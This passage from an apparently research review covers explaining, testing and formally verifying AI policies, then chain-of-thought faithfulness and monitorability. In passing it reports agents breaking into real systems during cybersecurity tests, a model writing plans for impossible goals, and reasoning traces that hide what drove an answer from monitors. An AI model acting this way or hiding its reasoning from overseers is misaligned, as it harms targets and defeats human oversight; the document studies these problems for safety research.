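### Tests on two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a key, and on Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers themselves chose ten concepts for each of two screens. For Sokoban, they asked students unfamiliar with the research to play and name whatever seemed relevant. Six students named 25 concepts for a version with a switch, and the researchers kept 18.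 Seven students named 38 for a version in which pushing the box from pink cells cost 10 instead of 1, and the researchers kept 32. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average.

The search identified the right precondition or cost in every test. Its confidence was above 99% for the Sokoban costs, 86% for one of the Montezuma foils and just over 50% for the other three. Those three depended on statements such as "not on the rope", which are true almost everywhere. The algorithm picked the right statements because it ruled out all the others. But the system is meant to withhold explanations below a confidence threshold, so a threshold of 60% would have suppressed these three correct explanations.

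Students then judged the explanations. Of 20 who saw a precondition explanation next to a shorter message that only pointed to the failed action, 19 found the precondition more useful. For cost explanations, the number who preferred the version with concepts is 16 of 20 in the paper's main table but 14 in its appendix. In a two-sided binomial test, 16 would be statistically significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.01), but 14 would not (p ≈ 0.12). Participants rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

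In another study, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After each invalid move, 23 players were shown the missing precondition, and 25 were shown a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a trained agent. Players shown the precondition took 44 seconds on average to finish, compared with 134 for those shown the map. However, "the switch must be on" is practically the solution to the puzzle, while players who see a highlighted switch still have to guess what to do with it.

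These explanations describe the rules of the games rather than the decisions of a trained network. The researchers produced the plans and foils by playing the games, and the classifiers took the game's memory or the screen as input. The researchers trained an agent only for the saliency maps. They suggest that classifiers could use a network's activations as input instead, but they did not test this.

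They also acknowledge that the method assumes the agent reasons correctly with its simulator. If it doesn't, the explanation can lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

Another problem is that many of the students' concepts described nearly the same thing, although the calculations treated them as independent. Suppose the commander has no concept for the lock but has one for a red light that is on whenever the door is locked. No sample would then rule out "the red light is off," and the commander might send someone to switch off the light. The warning about insufficient vocabulary appears only if no concept on the list correlates with the real cause.

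### Failures that a better policy would avoid

An engineer who only wants to know whether a policy works can skip the explanation and look for situations where the policy fails. But no policy can succeed in some situations. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022), from Jörg Hoffmann's group at Saarland University and its partners, therefore counts a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. For example, the robot's failure to reach the room counts as a bug if it stands forever at the locked door on C while B is open, but not if every route is impassable.

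To check for a bug exactly, a tester has to know how well the best policy would do, which means solving a planning problem for each test. The tester can use bounds on the best cost instead. The state is certainly a bug if the policy's cost is higher than that of a plan the tester already knows, and certainly not one if the policy's cost equals a lower bound on the cost of every plan. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

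Steinmetz and colleagues generated test states by random walks, a technique known as fuzzing. They steered the walks towards states where the policy did badly or that differed from those already tested. When they applied this to ASNets, neural networks designed for planning problems, the tests found bugs effectively, and the steered walks worked better than undirected ones.

The tester can also avoid most of the planning by comparing states, as in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023). In the rescue building, actions never require a fact to be false, so making another fact true cannot make the task harder. Suppose a trained policy takes B at a cost of 7 when C is locked, but takes the long way along C at a cost of 12 when C is unlocked. The best plan with C unlocked can cost at most 7, so the policy has a bug in that state.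 The tester doesn't need to find the short cut, which would cost only 5. Eisenhut and colleagues found bugs much faster with these comparisons than with tests based on search, and combining both was almost always best.

More recent work extends testing beyond cost. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov et al., 2025) applies it to safety in problems where actions can have several outcomes, and analyses which faults cause a failure. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin et al., 2025) applies testing to reinforcement learning, to produce better policies as well as find faults in existing ones.

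*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), from outside Hoffmann's group, describes a tool called AIProbe. It generates many different environments and tasks, then searches for plans without using the agent's model or reward. If the search finds a plan for a task the agent failed, the agent is at fault. If the search also fails, the task itself may be impossible, but this is less certain because the search stops at a fixed depth and could miss a longer plan. The search also needs to know what each action does.

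None of these tests says anything about the states they did not visit.

### Proving that a policy stays safe

A proof covers every state, but somebody has to specify exactly which system it applies to. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes checks of a single decision as the most mature kind of verification. For example, an engineer might require that a robot never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. A solver then looks for a sensor reading within that margin of error for which the network chooses "forward". If there is none, the requirement holds for all such readings. This kind of check does not cover where the robot's decisions lead later.

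Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) check whole sequences of a policy's decisions in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. They group states according to which of a set of conditions, or predicates, they satisfy, then work out which groups the policy could lead to from each group. If no chain of groups leads from the start to an unsafe state, the policy cannot reach an unsafe state from the start.

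For example, let *x* be a robot's distance in metres along a corridor whose floor has collapsed from 10 metres onwards. The robot starts at a whole number between 0 and 5. A very small network reads *x* and computes

ReLU(6 − x) + ReLU(x − 8)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. If the result is positive, the robot moves forward 3 metres. If it is 0, the robot moves back 1 metre. The robot therefore goes forward from 0 to 5 and back from 6, 7 and 8. At 9 the network has a dangerous flaw and sends the robot forward into the hole.

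A check of single decisions would find the flaw, but not whether the robot can ever get to 9. Predicate abstraction settles this in three rounds:

1. The first predicate is x ≥ 10, which gives one safe group and one unsafe group. The policy can get from the safe group to the unsafe one, because the safe group contains 9. But no real run takes the robot from its starting positions into the hole in one step.
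2. The second predicate is x ≥ 7, which picks out the positions from which a step forward ends in the hole. A chain still leads from 0–6 to 7–9 and then to the hole. It combines a step from 5 to 8 with a step from 9 to 12, and no real run can do that, because at 8 the network sends the robot back.
3. The third predicate is x ≥ 9, which separates 9 from 7 and 8.

| Group | What the robot does | Where it can end up |
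|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Forward from 0–5, back from 6 | 0–6 or 7–8 |
| 7–8 | Back | 0–6 or 7–8 |
| 9 | Forward | In the hole |

The robot cannot leave the first two groups if it starts in either of them, so it is safe from any start between 0 and 8, however long it runs.

The proof does not show that the robot gets anything done, and the robot ends up walking back and forth between 5 and 8 metres forever. The proof also depends on each step being exactly 3 metres. If the robot sometimes slid 4 metres on a wet floor, it could get from 5 to 9, and the network would then send it into the hole. The verifier would find this run only if the model included wet floors.

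In a corridor this short, trying every position would be quicker. With many variables, there are too many states to list, but a few well-chosen predicates may still be enough. In an earlier workshop version, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) define states by integer variables with limited ranges. Action conditions and effects must be linear, like x + 3, so that a solver can combine them with the network's arithmetic.

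The network makes this harder because every ReLU unit is either on or off. Two units have at most four combinations, and 64 units can have up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Solvers can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the difficulty still tends to grow quickly with the network's size.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that the 2022 method did better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and handled more problems than listing states or checking runs up to a fixed length. The test problems came from the planning literature, with unsafe conditions and uncertain outcomes added. The review also lists drawbacks: the method requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the problem, most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks, and a person has to supply the predicates.

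Hoffmann's group has since dealt with the last objection. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, generate the predicates automatically, using each false alarm to choose new ones, much as in the corridor. They compared their tool with an encoding of the same problems for nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, and only their tool proved any policy safe in the experiments. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, then chose predicates to suit the policy being verified. These methods still need a formal model. In 2026, ICAPS dedicated a workshop to this line of research, called "Reliability In Planning and Learning".

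### Turning activations into text

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal computations produce its output. They usually look for parts with a recognisable meaning and then for the connections between them. They do not need a domain model, which is a great advantage with language models because nobody could write one that covers everything people ask of them. But without one, they have no independent description against which to check their findings.

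Anthropic researchers have built a system that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation *h*, a long list of numbers from a middle or late layer, and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct *h*. The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can make a close reconstruction ĥ. The researchers measure its quality by

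1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The trained systems score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions miss part of what is in the activation.

This objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text the model was processing, then penalise drift during later training. The descriptions still contain invented details. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may mention a king who does not appear in it. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

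The descriptions are therefore most useful as hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, which independently confirmed the hypothesis.

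An intervention can also confirm an explanation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, but an explanation of route B would need this kind of test, which checks whether changing the stated reason changes the behaviour.

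With the concept-based method, the commander would learn that route C is locked, which is a fact about the building. A description of the rescue robot's activations might instead reveal something about its network, such as that it prefers route B because similar routes were open in training. That reason might also be made up, and the commander could not tell without a further test.

### The change of direction in interpretability

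Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. People investigating incidents such as break-ins during cybersecurity tests need to know what a model was representing when it acted. The team also expects models' written output to reveal less as they solve more problems internally. Lindsey reports that full accounts have been hard to get, while translating activations into text has gone better and already underlies monitors that Anthropic uses in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

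Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer, with experiments to measure progress.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, doubts that full understanding is so far off. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most neurons in even the largest models are now understandable. Many researchers had concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, because early image networks contained neurons that responded, for example, to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence. InceptionV1, the best-known example, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer.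 With later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons there can easily be interpreted.

If that is right, neurons could supply some of the concepts that users now have to provide. For example, an engineer might find a neuron that is active whenever a door is locked. But a domain model also has to specify what a locked door prevents and which action opens it.

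### What each method needs from a language model agent

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanation | A simulator, and concepts with labelled examples | A probable reason why one alternative fails or costs more | Missing or overlapping concepts, or an agent that does not act on its simulator |
| Policy testing | A way to run the agent, and a bound on what a better policy could achieve | That a particular failure was avoidable | States nobody tested |
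| Predicate abstraction | The whole network, a formal model and a definition of "unsafe" | That no run within the model is unsafe | Large networks, and anything outside the model |
| Text from activations | Access to activations, and a large amount of extra training | A hypothesis about what the network represents | Invented details, and no direct way to check them |

Testing is probably the easiest to transfer to a language model agent, because the tester only has to run the agent and show that something better was possible. In software, a better solution is often already known. Programmers have already fixed every issue in SWE-bench, for example, so an agent that fails on one has missed an existing solution. Searching for a legitimate route to the flag before Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have been equally useful.

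Concept-based explanation is harder to transfer to software projects. Sampling is possible on a copy of the project, but a command can fail for a great many reasons, and the user may never have heard of the relevant one, such as an outdated library.

Predicate abstraction seems unable to prove anything about a language model's own decisions, because it would have to pass billions of weights and a model of the environment to a solver. Engineers can instead leave the network out of the proof and show that no sequence of actions leads to harm. A barrier at 9 metres would make the corridor safe for any policy, including one that always walks forward. For a software agent, the equivalent is an isolated environment that cannot connect to real systems, whatever commands the agent issues. Such a proof still relies on a correct description of the environment, which the operators of Anthropic's tests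 did not have.

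## Reading a language model's reasoning as an explanation

A language model often writes pages of text before it gives an answer or takes an action. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is in ordinary language and looks like a person working through a problem. Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University argue that it does not show how the model reached its answer. If it did, a reader would have much of what a domain model offers without anyone having to write one. Before making this argument, the group spent several years testing whether language models can plan at all, and the evidence on that question has changed.

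### PlanBench and external checkers

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, including Kambhampati and Sreedharan, 2022) tests planning in domains from planning researchers' own competitions. Each prompt describes the available actions in English, gives at least one solved example and poses a new problem. A program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and a validator checks it, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

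The main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them and correctly predicted the result of a given sequence of actions 31.8% of the time. Even when the prompt contained the solution to the same problem with the goals in a different order, GPT-4 gave a valid plan only 76.8% of the time.

PlanBench also disguises the problems by replacing the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. A classical planner uses only the structure of the problem, so the disguise doesn't affect it. GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3% with misleading words. Kambhampati's group concluded that the model was mostly retrieving plans that resembled its training data.

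Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They proposed a division of labour:

1. The language model suggests a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics test whether the plan works, for instance with VAL, a program that runs a plan through a PDDL model. Soft critics judge matters of style such as explicability, and can be language models themselves.
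3. A controller turns the objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.
4. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

Any plan the loop returns is valid in the critics' model, but the loop may never find one. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. It solved only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld, because the language model rarely suggested anything close to a workable plan.

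One of their arguments was that a language model takes the same time to produce each token (a word or part of a word) however hard the question is, so it cannot be reasoning in any principled way. This limits the computation for each token, but a model that writes thousands of extra tokens before answering does more computation in total.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to do this. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The model solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks. When the researchers made the goal impossible, o1 recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan anyway in 54%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

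### Frontier models against classical planners

Jendrik Seipp of Linköping University gave the invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* on 29 June 2026. He reported that the latest frontier models beat the strongest classical planners on several benchmark domains. The results come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which also covers a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

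They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each language model had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The three planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two had each won a track of the competition. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45.

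| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
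| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than all three planners in four domains and worse than all three in the other four. In Rovers it solved fewer than half as many problems as LAMA. Using the best planner for each domain would have solved 253 problems, slightly more than Gemini did. Planners also need far less computation, since they run on one processor core and often finish in seconds. But GPT-3.5 had solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 only 20, so the claim that language models cannot plan is out of date.

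Gemini solved 245 of the original problems and 231 of the disguised ones. Its traces showed that it often recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone. It lost seven solutions in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, so remembering familiar puzzles probably explains little of its success.

The case for an external checker has held up better than the claim about planning. Gemini failed on 115 problems, and a user without a validator could not reliably tell its bad plans from its good ones. VAL does not establish that a plan is optimal, which model reconciliation requires. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan works, and say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. In his talk, Seipp recommended having a language model build components for a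 planner instead of writing the plans, which costs less and can preserve guarantees such as optimality.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Corrêa and colleagues took the traces as evidence of what Gemini had recognised. It is hard to test whether a large model's traces support that kind of reading, because there is no agreed way to check pages of loose prose. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every step of the trace.

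The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cell first. It ranks each cell by

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose a cell in column 5, row 2 is three steps from the start, and the goal is in column 9, row 4. Then g is 3, h is 4 + 2 = 6 and f is 9. The trace records the cell as "create 5 2 c3 c6" when the algorithm first reaches it, with a similar "close" line when the algorithm explores it. A checker replays these lines. It rejects a trace that goes through a wall, explores a cell out of turn or leads to a different path from the one in the final answer.

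The models had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from answers alone, and some from answers preceded by the correct A\* trace. The researchers shuffled the traces for a third group, so each maze came with the right answer but another maze's trace.

| Trained on | Tested on | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | The same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
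| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Mazes with loops | The same type | not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Mazes with loops | Cave-like mazes | not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet they mostly matched or outperformed the models trained on correct ones. A rescue robot that worked this way would print a log of its search through a different building, then take the right route. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. They infer that consistency in the training data matters more than meaning.

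This is good evidence that a trace can improve answers without being about the problem. Their second claim, that correct answers and valid traces are only loosely connected, holds under some conditions but not others. When the model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops solved such mazes correctly, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. Out of 1,000 mazes, that is about 781 correct answers with a valid trace, 18 with a faulty one, and 201 wrong answers. A reader who trusted only the answers with valid traces would seldom have been misled.

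In a separate test of longer problems, the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell to 51.8% on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. For the model trained on mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's traces stayed about 98% valid on the type of maze it was trained on, so this training does not always make traces less valid.

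Trace length was a poor guide to problem difficulty. Harder problems had longer traces on familiar mazes, but this relationship disappeared on a new type of maze. When the researchers removed the walls around the start and the goal, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often wrote until it ran out of space.

Swapping traces in the training data shows what a model needs to learn the task, but not whether a model that learned from correct traces uses its own trace to find the path. An engineer could test that by changing a line partway through the trace and seeing whether the path changes.

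### The case against traces as thought

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2025; ICML 2026) applies these results to large models. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so nothing in the training makes the trace correct. Phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute" may just imitate human writing. Readers who take them for signs of thought will trust the answer more than they should, and the paper recommends checking the answer instead.

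It adds that making traces readable can reduce accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on readable examples. OpenAI's legibility training also reduced accuracy.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They accept that a trace may contain meaningful passages, but say that a user cannot rely on them. They exempt requests a model sends to other software, because those have effects outside the model and have to make sense there. They also don't object to research on how traces help the model itself.

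Many researchers treat reasoning traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems present them as a way to interpret a model.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how traces affect users. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each one eight answers to hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Each participant saw one of five kinds of material.

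| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, people who saw the trace accepted more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. This does not support the conclusion, drawn by Palod and colleagues and repeated in the position paper, that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the arguments for and against accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points could easily be chance.

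Another result from the study fits their warning better. Participants who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise found that people's trust in reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion.

Even a perfectly accurate trace would be what Kambhampati's group called a soliloquy in 2017, an explanation that ignores what the listener believes. The commander needs only one fact, that route A is blocked, but it might appear many pages into the trace, or not at all if the reasoning assumed it without stating it.

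### What traces leave out

AI laboratories and independent researchers have mostly asked whether a trace is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what led to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording them (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). If the answer stays the same after a change, it probably did not depend on the part that changed. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the trace.

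Another test plants a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention the cue's influence. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did this in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate also depends on the kind of cue. *Lie to Me* describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

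Traces can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful, but not entirely.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the planted-cue test is too strict. A network does many computations at once, and no step-by-step account could include them all, so leaving out a cue does not make the rest of the trace false. This is a fair defence of the trace as a partial record, but it helps less if the omitted part decided the answer. The robot that takes route B out of habit, for example, truthfully reports that route A is blocked but leaves out the habit that determined its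 choice.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether traces contain the information developers need to monitor models in practice. The experiments in its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggested that they might. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad for remembering intermediate results and working through plans, which can be useful to an investigator even if its owner never meant it as an explanation.

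### Easy questions and hard ones

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Kambhampati's group used this fact in 2024 to argue that language models can't reason, and the scratchpad argument starts from it too. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than that computation allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The trace of a hard task should therefore contain reasoning that the model needed, but on an easy task the model may not need the trace to reach its answer.

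*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by altering traces and letting the models continue. The models still answered easy questions correctly despite the alterations, but on hard questions they followed the altered trace even when it was wrong. In an analysis of 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%. The pattern also appeared in a second family of models, although reasoning training weakened it in a version of DeepSeek-R1.

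In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared traces with activations in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the activations partway through the trace. On easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could often predict the answer long before a monitor that saw only the text. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions the reduction was at most 30%, so a much larger share of that text seems to have contributed to the answer.

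*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies the same idea to evaluation. It scores traces on how easily a reader can follow them and how much of the necessary reasoning they cover. It uses tasks chosen because they were hard for the leading models of the time.

A task that takes a person or an algorithm many steps may take a network fewer. In the maze experiments, A\* needs thousands of tokens to record its search, but a model with swapped traces found the path without writing any of that search down. Developers therefore have to alter a trace to test whether it is necessary. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures difficulty relative to the model, so as models improve, more tasks will become easy for them and fewer traces will be informative. Anthropic's interpretability team expects the same trend.

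### Users and developers

The two sides directly disagree about whether a language model's "aha" can mark a change of mind. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change of mind, but that a language model has no internal state that could change in this way. Boppana and colleagues found that such phrases and backtracking occur almost exclusively in responses where the probes show a large shift in the predicted answer. This association is across whole responses, so it doesn't prove that each "aha" marks a shift. But it was measured in large models, including the one whose "aha" started the argument, and it is evidence against the view that these phrases are only imitation.

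They also disagree about safety monitoring. In a 2025 paper, a large group of researchers including Dragan, Krakovna and Rohin Shah called readable traces a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety and asked developers to preserve them. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the group itself concedes how weak the connection is, and that it seems unwise to depend on traces until better evidence shows that they correspond to internal computation. But the connection can be fragile and still exist, and the experiments with altered traces are more than circumstantial evidence for it, because they show that the text affects the answer on hard tasks. They do not show that the text describes what happens inside the network.

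Much of the remaining dispute arises because people are asking about different models and different readers. The maze models learned one task from one kind of text. Large models learn from vast amounts of human writing, where the reasoning is usually relevant to the conclusion, so their traces may be more meaningful than the maze results suggest. Kambhampati's group has some evidence against this. They fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters on the maze traces and got largely similar results, and a related study of question answering found that training on incorrect traces could even work better than training on correct ones. In both cases, though, the researchers supplied the bad traces. The results show that a large model can learn to answer well after writing nonsense, but they don't show how often it does so without such training.

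Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace, while a developer can read the original. This complicates Corrêa and colleagues' use of Gemini's traces, since they may have been reading summaries.

A trace that sounds convincing whether the answer is right or wrong is little help to a user who wants to know which it is. For a plan, the validator VAL is a better check. But a developer may want to know whether an agent noticed that it was attacking a real company, and no validator can check that. Anthropic used the models' written reasoning as part of the evidence on this point when it investigated the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. If a trace shows an agent recognising a real target, that is worth following up, even if most traces leave such things out. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that nothing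 was wrong.

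## Why some ideas crossed and others did not

An idea can pass from one research community to another as a word, a question or a method. OpenAI's researchers used the word "legibility" without its mathematics. Planning researchers adopted the question of misspecified objectives and gave their own answer. Research on side effects was the only area where both groups regularly cited each other's methods and explained why they preferred their own.

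### The six cases compared

| Idea | What it needs | Formalism | Did it cross? | Does it work on learned policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | The robot's model, and the person's model or a set of candidates | Classical planning | Barely, from planning to alignment: research on explaining rewards cites its user studies | Not shown; language models have replaced only the formal description of the person's beliefs |
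| Explicability, legibility and predictability | The costs and goals an observer has in mind, or people's feedback | Costs of robot movements, classical planning, Bayesian inference | The word "legibility" went from robotics to OpenAI, but the mathematics did not | Explicability: yes, in navigation and driving tasks. Legibility: yes for language models, but with a different definition |
| Expectation alignment | The world as the person believes it to be, the real world, and someone to ask | Classical planning, then MDPs | The question went from alignment to planning, and the planners' answer appeared at NeurIPS | Mixed results with language models and a simulated user |
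| Avoiding side effects | A simulator and a baseline, or a list of features and someone to ask | MDPs, later classical planning | Yes, in both directions | Partly: a penalty limits harm by language model agents if somebody has defined the harm in advance |
| Explaining and checking networks with symbols | A simulator and labelled concepts, or the network and a formal model | Preconditions and costs, predicate abstraction | Partly, from planning to machine learning, but interpretability teams at AI companies mostly work without it | Tests and proofs work on small networks, but nobody has proved a language model safe this way |
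| Reasoning traces as explanations | The trace, and a way to check or alter it | None in general; logs of A\* search in the maze experiments | Yes, as a dispute: planning researchers published their criticism at ICML | All the evidence comes from trained models, and it conflicts |

Six cases are too few to decide between several explanations, especially as some cases fit more than one. But a case can show that an explanation is incomplete if an idea crossed despite the supposed obstacle, or did not cross even though the obstacle was absent. Researchers have also given reasons for their choices, and this evidence is more direct but usually covers only one person or team.

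### Models that people can read

Model reconciliation is the clearest case of an idea held back by its need for a readable domain model. Each correction it gives is a statement from the planner's model, M^R, and a trained network contains no such statements. The planners' query method for side effects depends on a list of features, and Krakovna's and Turner's groups gave related reasons for not adopting it. Because both groups were explaining their own choices, their reasons are better evidence than a pattern in the table.

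Planning researchers have continued to require written models even when working with language models. Sikes and Sreedharan gave each language model both the robot's model and the user's, and assumed that the two described the world with the same set of facts. A developer who wanted to do the same for an ordinary chatbot would first have to write both models.

Two ideas do not fit this explanation. Explicable policy search learns from people's feedback and needs no symbolic model, yet OpenAI's researchers based their legibility work on interactive proofs instead. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible for a language model agent, but alignment researchers still cited it and built on it.

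The difference may be that relative reachability needs a model that a program can run, but a person doesn't have to be able to read it. A machine can in principle learn such a model, as Lindner and colleagues later showed for a related method. Both groups object to the lists that somebody has to write for the query method, not to models in general.

### Models of what people believe
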